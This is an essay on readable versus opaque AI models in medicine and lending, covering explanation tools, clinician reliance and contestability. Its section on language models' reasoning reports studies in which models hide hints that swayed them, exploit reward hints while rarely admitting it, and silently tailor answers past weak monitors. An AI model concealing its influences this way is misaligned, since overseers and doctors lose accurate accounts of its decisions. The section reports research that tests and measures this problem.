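The choice would be easy if readable models were just as accurate. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that accuracy and readability necessarily conflict. Her claim is mainly about structured data with meaningful features, such as a table of patients' ages and blood pressures. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid, the performance of different algorithms on a fixed dataset varied by at most 1%. Her team gained much more by reading the results, finding mistakes in the data and trying again.

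Her best-known example comes from criminal justice. COMPAS is a commercial score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions, and calculating it takes more than 130 items of information. Rudin compares it with a list of rules produced by a method called CORELS, which looks for the list that minimises

share of training cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules.

If λ is 0.01, the method adds a rule only if it cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. The resulting list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County, Florida, these three rules were about as accurate as COMPAS.

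Short models also give staff fewer chances to make clerical errors. If a form has 130 items and staff have an independent 1% chance of entering each one wrongly, 73% of forms will contain at least one error.

This is a strong argument against paying for COMPAS, but it is weak evidence about whether complex models are more accurate. COMPAS is opaque because its owner keeps it secret. According to Rudin, it isn't a machine learning model, and its documentation suggests that it would be readable if it were public.

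Recent comparisons on tables of data are more informative. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (Krishnamoorthy, 2026) tested several methods on 24 real and 16 artificial datasets. The explainable boosting machine (EBM), a readable model from the same family as the pneumonia model, did slightly better than the paper's own, more compact readable models. The compact models still had an average AUC within 0.014 of opaque methods that combine many decision trees, with roughly 14 to 28 times fewer parts to inspect.

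However, those tree methods are no longer the strongest competition. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 models on 51 datasets chosen from more than a thousand. Neural networks did best on average once the researchers combined several versions of each. On datasets with up to 10,000 training cases, a network already trained on other data won by a large margin.

But TabArena ranks models by Elo rating, which reflects how often one model beats another, not by how much. A model that won ten out of eleven comparisons by a tiny margin would lead by about 400 points. The benchmark also leaves out data that shift over time, as hospital data often do.

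So a hospital with tabular data has good reason to expect a readable model to come close to an opaque one in accuracy, but it has to check this on its own task and should try more than one readable model. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets and found that none was consistently best at sorting cases into categories. *XNNTab* (2025) describes a readable neural network that beat the usual readable models on nearly all of the datasets tested and matched the opaque ones on two. A hospital that tries only logistic regression may therefore overestimate how much accuracy it would lose by choosing a readable model.

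Anyone choosing a readable model should also check that people can read it. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, objects that the plots EBMs produce for pairs of features are often so irregular that practitioners can't compare them with what they know about the subject. He limits each plot to a simple bell shape, and on six datasets the resulting models were about as accurate as models built from single-feature curves. A model can also have too many terms to read. Caruana and colleagues' model for predicting hospital readmission had 4,456, so they showed only the six that added most to each patient's risk. A hospital could test readability by planting a mistake like the asthma rule in a model and seeing whether its doctors find it.

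The choice is different for images and language than for tabular data. Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision, and *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) describes deep networks as generally the best performers wherever data are plentiful. A doctor can interpret each column of a table but not a single pixel, so even a short list of pixel weights would be no use to her.

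Rudin thinks that designers can still build some readability into image models, for example by making them compare a new image with past cases. The doctor could then see which old X-ray the model had matched with her patient's, though probably not how it had judged them similar. Some language tasks have no readable alternative, because no set of rules or curves can summarise a patient's notes.

The cardiac network falls in between. A cardiologist could measure the slurred signal it revealed and enter the measurement in a readable model. But the network seems to draw its predictions from the whole tracing, so the readable model would probably predict less accurately.

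Rudin suggests that the law could forbid companies from deploying an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate readable one exists. Her milder proposal would require companies to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. Hospitals can ask sellers for this information even without a law. But sellers have little reason to try hard with readable methods, so it would be better to have someone independent build the readable models.

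### From a correct answer to a treated patient

Hatherley and colleagues argue that an opaque model may do patients less good than a readable one even if it is more accurate, because a correct answer helps only if somebody acts on it. They cite research on algorithm aversion, in which people keep rejecting an algorithm's advice even after seeing it perform well. This is most common among experts in the subject and people who have seen the algorithm make a mistake, and when the algorithm seems opaque.

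Imagine 100 sick patients, and suppose that only those whom a model finds can get treatment.

| | Opaque model | Readable model |
|---|---|---|
| Sick patients the model finds | 90 | 87 |
| Share of these that doctors act on | 90% | 95% |
| Sick patients treated | 81 | about 83 |

The readable model finds three fewer patients than the opaque one, but doctors who use it treat about two more. It leads to more treated patients as long as doctors act on more than about 93% (81/87) of its correct warnings.

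Hatherley and colleagues therefore reply to London that always preferring the more accurate model may also be, in his phrase, a lethal prejudice. They add that even if doctors' dislike of opaque systems is irrational, designers have to take it into account. Accuracy also matters less for some uses. Some pathologists, for example, want a system only to point out suspicious areas, which they will examine anyway.

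The less accurate model could therefore be better for patients, but this doesn't show that it usually is. Hatherley and colleagues wrote that there was little evidence that even the most accurate systems helped patients. Since then, the Taiwanese trial has found fewer deaths among patients whose doctors received warnings without reasons, so opacity doesn't always stop doctors from acting usefully. The trial didn't test a readable model, which might have done better still. Doctors may also become less wary once a hospital shows them a system's record on their own patients.

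False alarms can also change the result. Suppose there are also 1,000 healthy patients, and the opaque model flags 50 of them while the readable one flags 60. If doctors act on false alarms as often as on correct warnings, they will treat 45 healthy people with the opaque model and 57 with the readable one. The readable model leads doctors to treat about two more sick people, but also 12 more healthy ones. It is the better choice only if a needless treatment does less than about a seventh of the harm of leaving a sick person untreated.

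If reading the model helped doctors reject half of its false alarms, they would treat only 30 healthy people, and the readable model would be better on both counts. So the hospital needs to know whether reading a model leads doctors to act on more of its answers in general or on more of the correct ones in particular.

Lim and colleagues expect a model's reasons to help with this, and think doctors and nurses can also learn from those reasons. They imagine a nurse who can't say why she suspects that a patient with breathing trouble is going into cardiac arrest. A model makes the same prediction and identifies the breathing pattern, so she can watch for it in future patients.

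They also cite a real case in which a model predicted how cardiac arrest patients would respond to a form of life support. The model used creatinine, a substance doctors measure in the blood to check the kidneys. This led to a new score that includes creatinine and helps decide who should get the treatment.

Benefits like these can reach patients the model never assesses, so comparing models' accuracy doesn't capture these benefits. Lim and colleagues consider them a reason to prefer a model whose reasons doctors can see, but think greater accuracy can outweigh them. The benefits also depend on doctors seeing the model's real reasons, which an after-the-fact explanation may not show. Even an accurate account of the model's reasons can teach doctors something false. A trainee who believed everything in the pneumonia model would have learned that asthma protects people. Most doctors know that's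 wrong, but they might be less sure about chest pain.

### What data would settle the choice

The best evidence would be a trial that randomly assigned patients to care with the opaque model, care with the readable model, or usual care. It would measure how many sick people got treatment, how many healthy people got treatment they didn't need, and how everyone fared afterwards.

Such a trial might have to be very large. Researchers would need about 8,600 sick patients for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 81% and 82.65% of sick patients treated, at the usual 5% significance level. If 5% of patients were sick, the trial would need around 170,000 patients per model, for a total more than three times that of the Swedish mammography trial.

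A hospital can learn a lot from two smaller studies. In the first, it runs both models on the same past patients and examines the cases where they disagree. In the second, it gives its doctors realistic cases, each with the output of one model chosen at random, and records how often they follow the model when it is right and when it is wrong. Combining the results gives a rough version of the calculation above for its own staff. To find out whether doctors are learning from the readable model, the hospital could test them without any model before they start using it and again a year later.

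If the models still look about equally good, the readable one is the better choice because staff can inspect and correct it. Sometimes the opaque model is so much more accurate that it is the better choice. If it found 95 of the 100 sick patients and the readable one found 80, doctors who acted on 90% of the opaque model's correct warnings would treat about 86 people. With the readable model, they would treat at most 80, even if they acted on every warning.

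## Whether explanations are true and whether they help

A hospital that chooses an opaque model can still get explanations of its answers. The seller may supply a tool that lists what influenced each prediction, and a language model will give reasons if asked. Such an explanation may be unfaithful, meaning it misreports what produced the answer. A faithful explanation may still not help doctors tell right answers from wrong ones. The hospital has to check for each problem separately, because a tool that passes one check can fail the other.

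### How LIME explains an answer

LIME, the tool in the badminton example, experiments on a model from the outside. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) designed it to work with any model that sorts cases into categories. It follows these steps.

1. Describe the case as a list of details that can be present or absent, such as symptoms, words or patches of an image.
2. Make many altered copies of the case with some details removed at random.
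3. Run the model on every copy and record its answers.
4. Give more weight to the copies that are most like the original.
5. Find the short weighted sum that best matches the model's answers on the copies. Its weights are the explanation.

Suppose a simple sepsis model uses a different rule for each age group. For patients over 65, it gives a risk of 50% if they are confused and 10% if they aren't. For younger patients, it uses fever instead of confusion, with the same two risks. If a 70-year-old arrives with both confusion and a fever, the model gives a risk of 50%, and it would give the same risk without the fever.

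A case with three details has only eight versions, so LIME can try them all. In this example, each change to the original halves a version's weight.

| Over 65 | Confused | Fever | Model's risk | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 50% | 1 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 50% | 1/2 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 10% | 1/2 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 50% | 1/2 |
| Yes | No | No | 10% | 1/4 |
| No | Yes | No | 10% | 1/4 |
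| No | No | Yes | 50% | 1/4 |
| No | No | No | 10% | 1/8 |

The best-fitting sum, in percentage points, is

risk ≈ 10 + 27 × confused + 13 × fever + 0 × over 65,

where each detail counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent. For this patient the sum comes to 50, exactly the model's answer, but it credits the fever with 13 points. If the doctor knew that the fever was a harmless reaction to yesterday's vaccination, she might take the warning less seriously, although the model would have given the same warning without the fever.

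The mistake happens because the patient is younger in half of the copies, and the model applies its rule for younger patients to those. If each change cut a copy's weight to a tenth instead of a half, the fever would get only about 4 points. So the explanation depends on a setting that the doctor probably never sees.

### How far to trust such tools

Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, study models that switch between rules like this. They prove that Shapley values, a popular alternative to LIME, can credit features that the model didn't use for the case in question, even when the calculation is exact and the features are unrelated to each other. (A Shapley value averages a feature's effect over all combinations of the other features.) They report that LIME has the same problem and can also give different explanations of the same answer on different runs, because it makes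 its copies at random. Their results mostly concern models made of simple linear pieces, but many neural networks have that form.

LIME does better on simpler models. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, proved that LIME finds meaningful features when the model is a weighted sum, though poor settings can make it miss important ones. Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on readable models, where they could see which features the model used. The models used at most ten features per case, and LIME recovered more than 90% of them. The researchers did not count it as an error when LIME included a feature that the model hadn't used.

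They also acknowledged that there may be no faithful weighted sum if the model behaves in a complicated way even for inputs close to the case. A user can get some warning of this by checking how well the sum fits the altered copies. In the sepsis example, the sum predicts a 37% risk for the same patient without a fever, while the model predicts 50%.

Testing the model directly is often better. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that a family of methods that includes SHAP, a tool based on Shapley values, can do no better than random guessing at some questions about how a model behaves. LIME isn't one of their examples. They found that for a definite question, running the model repeatedly can work better than many complex tools. To find out whether the fever mattered, the doctor or the seller could remove it from the record and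 run the model again. The risk would stay at 50%. Removing one detail at a time wouldn't reveal the role of age, though, because age matters only when the patient has just one of the two symptoms.

### Whether language models report what influenced them

Many language models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning may not show how the model reached its answer. To test whether it does, researchers introduce something they expect to influence the answer and check whether the reasoning mentions it.

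In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) asked models 498 multiple-choice questions, first normally and then with a hint that pointed to a wrong option, such as a statement that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If a model switched to the hinted option, Young counted the hint as having influenced it. A second AI model then judged whether the first model's reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint.

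Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic had developed the six kinds of hint for *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). According to Young, they found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it. Training that rewarded correct answers made the reasoning somewhat more faithful, but the improvement levelled off. When training taught a model to exploit hints for reward, its reasoning mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

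Young tested 12 models whose weights are public and found higher rates, from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The average over 10,276 answers influenced by hints was 69.7%. Larger models weren't consistently better. Rates varied a lot with the kind of hint.

| What the hint said | Influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
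| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question list this answer as correct | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

These percentages depend heavily on how the reasoning is judged. Under a more lenient method that counted certain key phrases as an acknowledgement, the average was 82.6% and the figure for the professor hint was 97.3%. The models had usually mentioned the professor, but the stricter judge often found that the reasoning didn't present the professor's view as a basis for the answer. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this study, almost twice its earlier figure. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed and that his judge used a broader definition. None of these numbers should therefore be treated as a fixed property of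 a model.

Users may also see less than the researchers did. In a rough keyword count, an acknowledgement of an influence appeared in about 87.5% of the models' private reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. A doctor who sees only the final answer, or a company's summary of the reasoning, could easily miss an influence mentioned in the full reasoning.

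Documents that a model retrieves can also influence it. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, along with cues about which answer the user would prefer. The cues came either in the user's message or through a tool that returned material such as emails and browsing history. Some cues stated the preference outright, and others implied it.

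In all 15 models, the reasoning was less likely to mention a decision to tailor the answer if the signs came through the tool, and less likely if the model had to infer the preference. The gap between the two routes ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. Gema and colleagues also calculated

share of answers silently tailored = share that follow the preference × (1 − share of those whose reasoning says so).

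If half of a model's answers follow the preference and the model discloses this in its reasoning for 60% of those, it tailors 20% of all its answers without disclosing it. Telling the models that a monitoring system would review their reasoning didn't reliably reduce undisclosed tailoring. A strong AI monitor that read the whole transcript had an AUC of only 0.71 to 0.73 at spotting tailored answers, and removing the written reasoning from the transcript lowered the AUC by at most 0.02.

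A model that reads patients' records also relies heavily on retrieved documents, which may include an earlier doctor's guess. If that guess influenced the model's answer but its explanation listed only blood tests, the doctor using the model could mistake the answer for an independent second opinion. None of these studies tested clinical records, however.

Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes work by Arcuschin and colleagues, who found that a model may answer yes both when asked whether X is greater than Y and when asked whether Y is greater than X, and give reasoning for each answer. The paper's own method is to change parts of a question and see whether the answer changes. This revealed further cases in which the reasoning did not mention an important part of the decision.

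Zaman and Srivastava (2026), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that leaving out a hint doesn't by itself prove that reasoning is unfaithful. They recommend other tests as well, such as corrupting the written reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. Their objection is fair as to what the percentages mean, because an account can leave something out and still be accurate about the rest. But the omission still harms the doctor who wants a second opinion, even if everything in the account is true.

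### People's accounts of their own reasons

People also misreport what influenced them. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but 40% of shoppers chose the one on the far right and only 12% the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour by working out what would plausibly have caused it, rather than by observing what did.

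Petter Johansson and colleagues went further in 2005 by getting people to explain choices they hadn't made. Participants looked at 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and chose the more attractive face in each pair. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons. In three trials, the experimenter used a card trick to give them the rejected photograph instead. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, participants missed 87% of the swaps at the time and still hadn't noticed 70% after the experiment. Some people justified their choice by citing features that only the rejected face had.

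Researchers call this choice blindness. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports that the explanations of real and swapped choices didn't differ significantly in certainty, detail or emotion, so a listener would have had trouble telling them apart. Other studies have since found the effect in consumer preferences, moral decisions and people's reports of their own symptoms, according to *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*.

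These experiments show that people can sincerely give false reasons, but not how often. Choosing between two strangers' faces matters little to most people, and a surgeon may know much better why she decided to operate. Some participants may also have noticed the swaps without reporting them, and *Restoring sight in choice blindness* presents evidence from pupil measurements that this can happen.

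Still, if the alternative is a doctor whose stated reasons nobody has tested either, these results make it unfair to reject an AI system just because its stated reasons may be unfaithful. The results also support the practice of Klein's interviewers, who avoided asking nurses why they had reached a judgement.

### Faithful to the model but wrong about the world

Scientists often explain a model's predictions in the hope of learning about what it predicts. Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that this requires more than a reliable model and a faithful explanation.

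1. To show that a model is reliable, researchers compare its predictions with what happened.
2. To show that an explanation is faithful, they compare it with what the model does.
3. Neither comparison checks whether the model reaches its predictions in the way that the world produces the outcomes.
4. So the two results together can't show how the world works, even if the model and the explanation are both perfect.

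A model that predicts which patients will die within a week might rely mainly on whether the hospital chaplain has visited them. Its predictions could be excellent, and an explanation that cited the visits would be faithful to how the model works. But cancelling the visits wouldn't prevent any deaths, because the visits don't cause them.

A good enough model would have to capture the real causes if it also predicted correctly what happens when people intervene, for example by sending the chaplain to patients chosen at random. Oh and Jin can accept this, because they count such experiments as the outside evidence that a claim about causes needs. They conclude that a faithful explanation can suggest a hypothesis, but researchers have to test it against the world. For example, only further work on patients' hearts can show what causes the slurred ECG signal.

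They also agree that a model's reliability can be enough to justify believing its predictions. As long as the chaplain keeps visiting the same kinds of patients, a doctor can use the chaplain model to identify which patients are at risk, but not to decide what to treat.

Language models' explanations can also be wrong about the world when their advice is good. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, had models try to make computer programs run faster, a task in which the causes of success are hard to observe. The models' changes worked 31 percentage points more often than their explanations matched the measurements. In a second task, choosing settings for training a machine-learning model, the measurements revealed much more, and the explanations were right 30 points more often than the changes worked. The explanations sounded equally coherent in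 both tasks. Two tasks are too few to establish a general pattern, but they show that a good explanation and good advice don't always go together.

### Measuring reliance

Even a true explanation is useful to a doctor only if she makes better decisions with it. Researchers usually study this by giving people advice that is sometimes wrong. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, define over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Both are easy to express as rates:

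over-reliance = wrong answers accepted / wrong answers shown

under-reliance = correct answers rejected / correct answers shown

In 20 of the 22 studies reviewed, participants answered both before and after seeing the AI's advice. Researchers can therefore count only the cases where the person initially disagreed with the AI, since someone who agreed from the start may not have relied on it. This design may also make people look more careful than they are at work, where they often see the AI's answer first.

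Accuracy alone can't show whether explanations improve people's judgement. Suppose people answer 100 yes-or-no questions with help from an AI that answers 80 of them correctly.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct AI answers accepted | 60 of 80 | 72 of 80 |
| Wrong AI answers accepted | 10 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Under-reliance | 25% | 10% |
| Over-reliance | 50% | 70% |
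| Final answers that are right | 70 | 78 |

The explanations raise the score by eight points, but people accept more of the AI's answers, both right and wrong. Someone who accepted every answer without checking would have scored 80. If the AI were right only half the time, the same change in behaviour would lower the score from about 63 to 60.

### What happened when people got explanations

Even experienced professionals can rely far too much on AI. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced group rated about 20% correctly and the most experienced about 45%.

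In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), a randomised study of 457 American hospital clinicians, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations alert people to bad answers. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Some of the AI predictions they saw came from a model with a systematic bias, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia in anybody aged 80 or over. Half of the design added heat maps as explanations. For the biased models, these highlighted areas of the X-ray that were irrelevant to the diagnosis.

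Without any AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Their accuracy with AI was roughly as follows.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased models did far more harm than the ordinary ones did good. With the biased models, the heat maps helped by only 2.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval: −2.7 to 7.2). The heat maps showed evidence of the bias, but the clinicians mostly didn't use it. These were written cases with no real patients, so clinicians may have looked less carefully than they would on a ward, though a busy ward leaves less time to study a heat map.

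A wider review, *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), combined the results of 106 experiments and found a similar pattern. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two working alone. Whether the AI explained its answers made no significant difference. The average covers many kinds of task, and combinations tended to do better when the people were more accurate than the AI on their own, presumably because they were then better at knowing when to overrule it.

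*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, reports an experiment in which 308 people used a language model to answer factual questions. Explanations made participants rely more on the model's answers, whether correct or incorrect. Participants relied less on incorrect answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

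The studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, which run to the end of 2025, also had mixed results. The reviewers classed the effect of the interventions, which include explanations, as positive in seven studies, negative in five and absent or unclear in six. This count ignores the size of the effects, and 20 of the 22 studies used novices, so it gives a hospital little reason to assume either that an explanation tool will help its doctors or that it won't.

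### When an explanation makes an error easy to spot

Explanations seem to help most when they let people check the answer quickly. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in five experiments with 731 participants, reported in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). People had to find the exit of a maze, and a simulated AI suggested one. A hard maze takes a long time to solve, but if the AI also highlights its route, anyone can follow the line and see whether it runs into a wall. These explanations reduced over-reliance in hard mazes, but helped less when they were harder to follow. People also relied less on wrong advice when the researchers offered more money for correct answers.

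This suggests that people often accept bad advice because checking it takes too much effort, which designers can reduce. The highlighted route lowers *k*, the effort of checking in the earlier rule about when a check is worth making. Sources can do the same for a factual claim, and the experienced nurse did it for the doctor by listing symptoms he could see for himself.

A heat map on an X-ray usually doesn't make the system's answer easier to check. It shows the doctor where the system found something, but she still has to decide whether the shadow is a tumour. It helps mainly when the highlighted area is absurd, and the clinicians in Jabbour's study often failed to act even on that. A hospital would probably gain more from a system that quotes the lines of a patient's record that support its answer, with links to the originals. The quotations can be useful even if they don't accurately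 show how the system reached its answer, because the doctor can judge for herself whether they support it. But she would still have to look for evidence that the system left out.

Before buying a system, a hospital can test whether its explanations help doctors. The test would be much like one comparing an opaque model with a readable one, except that a randomly chosen half of the doctors get explanations and the other half don't. It should include enough wrong answers from the system to measure over-reliance, and some of the doctors should see the system's answer before forming their own judgment, as they would at work.

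### Finding faults before launch

Developers have more use for explanations than doctors do, because developers can compare many explanations and have time to investigate. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a model that sorted internet posts into those about Christianity and atheism. It was 94% accurate on posts held back from training, but using the explanation method LIME, they found that it relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in the headers. In the training data, 99% of the posts with that word were about atheism. On a new collection of websites, the model was only 57.3% accurate. A version trained on cleaned data scored lower on the held-back posts, at 88.6%, but reached 69.0% on the websites.

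They then showed explanations to online workers who weren't experts in machine learning. The workers were generally good at picking the version that would do better on new websites, although the ordinary test favoured the other one. Other workers improved the worse model by crossing out words that seemed irrelevant. Three rounds took less than 11 minutes of work per finished model, and the new versions did much better on the websites.

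In another test, the researchers deliberately trained a model to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its answers, two of them wrong. Ten students trusted the model, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After seeing explanations that highlighted the snow, only three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The students saw only a bad model, so the experiment can't show whether explanations would also have made them distrust a good one.

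Relying on snow is also easy to recognise as a mistake. Julius Adebayo and colleagues trained models to rely on misleading signals and checked whether several kinds of explanation revealed them, in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). The explanations were ineffective when the user didn't already know what to look for, especially if the signal was something like a slight blur in the background. Some methods also indicated that a model relied on a misleading signal when it didn't.

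Developers can rule out false leads by testing them. If an explanation suggests that a model relies on snow, they can paste the same husky onto grass and see whether the answer changes. A hospital should ask the seller which faults explanations helped it find and how it confirmed them. The hospital should still test the system at more than one site, because explanations can miss faults.

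## What affected people are owed and what the law requires

Suppose a bank has tested an opaque model on recent local applicants and found that it predicts defaults better than any loan officer. The bank then has good reason to believe the model's answer about the next applicant. It is less clear that the bank may refuse her a loan because of that answer and tell her nothing more.

In *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, Smart, James and colleagues (2020) distinguish epistemic justification, which makes a belief proper to hold, from moral justification, which makes it proper to act on that belief in a way that affects someone.

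1. A reliable process can justify belief in its output, even if nobody can explain the output.
2. A decision that seriously affects a person must also be open to challenge, and somebody has to answer for it.
3. Nobody can argue with a model or tell it about special circumstances, and a model can't bear responsibility.
4. So a good record alone doesn't morally justify such a decision.

One of their examples is COMPAS, the courts' risk score. A model may correctly estimate how many of 10,000 similar prisoners the police will arrest again, but it can't be used to explain why one particular prisoner would be among them. Nor can that prisoner present anything that ought to count in his favour. Smart and colleagues conclude that organisations need to build human processes, a moral "wrapper", around such models so that people could contest a decision and hold the model's designers and users to account.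 They give few details, beyond saying that the processes should be carefully designed and tested.

The conclusion seems right, but it depends less on opacity than they suggest. They say the prisoner can't argue with the model because it is opaque. But the three-rule list that Rudin compared with COMPAS is fully readable, and the prisoner couldn't argue with that either. Reading the rules would help him by showing which facts to dispute, but he would still need a judge who listens to him and has the power to depart from the score. A court can arrange that for either kind of model.

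### A tumour scan and a refused loan

If a hospital's AI system flags a shadow on a patient's scan, the patient and the hospital both want to know whether it is cancer, and they can usually find out with a biopsy. If the patient knows how often the system's flags are right and is free to refuse the biopsy, she has most of what she needs, though she might still like an explanation.

A patient whom the system wrongly clears has no reason to challenge the result, so a complaints procedure won't help her until she gets ill. The hospital has to look for these mistakes itself, and someone there has to be accountable for them.

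A bank and an applicant want different things. The bank also never learns whether someone it turned down would have repaid, so it has no equivalent of the biopsy to check those decisions against. It may also have little incentive to look for mistakes. Suppose it handles 10,000 applications a year, and in 50 of them a wrong figure in the file turns an approval into a refusal. Correcting all 50 would raise the model's accuracy by at most half a percentage point, yet each of the 50 applicants has a serious complaint. The model could also predict correctly by using information the law forbids lenders to consider, such as race.

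If the hospital used its scan scores to decide who gets the last place in a treatment programme, a patient who missed out would be in much the same position as the loan applicant.

### Finding a mistake and challenging it

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) defines contestability as giving a person information they can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked. To justify a review, the information only has to show a serious possibility that the decision was wrong.

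Counterfactual explanations describe a change to the inputs that would have changed the output, such as "the bank would have approved the loan if your income had been $5,000 higher". An organisation can produce them easily by running the model again, and most people understand them. But even a true counterfactual may be useless to someone who wants to challenge the decision.

In one of their cases, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because incorrect figures in her file make her debts look too high for her income. Suppose the bank refuses anyone whose yearly debt payments exceed 40% of income. Aisha earns $50,000 and pays $15,000, or 30%, but her file still includes a car loan she has paid off, which raises the recorded payments to $25,000, or 50%. The bank could truthfully tell her it would have approved an income of $62,500, and she might conclude that she earns too little. If it told her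 it would have approved a ratio of 40%, she could see that something was wrong. Huang and Grote point out that the bank could more easily show her the file and ask whether it is correct.

Discrimination is harder to detect. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for low-skilled service jobs with employers who used a personality test to screen candidates. To challenge a rejection, he would need to know that a better test result would have got him an interview. He would also need to show that his illness had lowered his result but didn't affect his work, and he had reports from earlier jobs to support the second point. Being told that he would have got the job with a PhD wouldn't help him challenge the rejection, even if it were true.

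An employer could deliberately choose the harmless counterfactual, a practice that Huang and Grote, following Sullivan and Kasirzadeh, call explanation hacking. Checking every counterfactual takes a lot of work because features can matter in combination. A model might reject a woman who isn't white and still reject her if she were white or if she were a man, but accept her if she were both. Two features give three changes to test and ten give 1,023, even if each feature has only one alternative value.

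A model can also use a legitimate pattern that doesn't fit the person. Huang and Grote imagine a model that predicts chronic fatigue for Yaojun because he is vegan and vegan diets often contain little iron. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder, and his problem is too much iron. Learning that the prediction depended on his diet could show him that it is probably wrong, but only if he or somebody helping him knew enough medicine to see why his diet mattered.

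Huang and Grote propose letting people ask the model a limited number of their own "what if" questions, with help from a case worker who knows the system and the subject. They limit the number because answers to many questions could let someone reconstruct the model or infer private information. They admit that the process would be expensive and that people who learn how a model works may game it. The expense seems easier to justify for a mortgage or a job than for a small purchase.

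Information can change a decision only if somebody then reconsiders it. Rereading the file may add little, but a reviewer can also consider evidence the model lacked, such as proof that Aisha has paid off her car. The bank can test its reviewers much as it tests the model, by mixing, say, 40 files with known mistakes into the appeals and counting how many the reviewers correct.

### Getting a different answer next time

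Some applicants accept the refusal and want to know how to get approved next year. Philosophers and computer scientists call this recourse. Test results don't help with it, and a new human decision about the old application helps only if it is in the applicant's favor. She needs a reason that concerns something she can change. For example, a job applicant can act on "you would have got an interview with one more internship", but not on "you would have got an interview if you were three years younger".

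But the age example might help him sue. People can't easily change most of the facts that reveal discrimination, so Huang and Grote conclude that we can't expect one counterfactual to serve both purposes. Advice about next time also assumes that the first decision was sound. Aisha might spend years trying to earn $62,500 when she should have complained about the car loan.

Even good advice may leave out how to make the suggested change. A counterfactual might include higher savings but no change in income, although earning more would help the loan applicant save. The bank may also retrain its model before she reapplies, in which case it could refuse her even if she has followed all the advice.

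### Consent and respect

A patient deciding whether to have a biopsy needs to know how likely the AI's flag is to be right, which the hospital can estimate from its tests of the system. She also needs to know what the biopsy involves and what could happen if she waits. She may have less use for an explanation of which pixels led to the flag.

Treatment recommendations can also depend on values. A system that aims for the longest survival might recommend chemotherapy to a patient who would rather have a few comfortable months at home. To consent properly, he needs to know what the system aims for, and the hospital can tell him that even if nobody can trace the calculation. It would also help if a doctor asked him what he wants. Consent protects a loan applicant less, because she may have no realistic choice but to accept the bank's methods.

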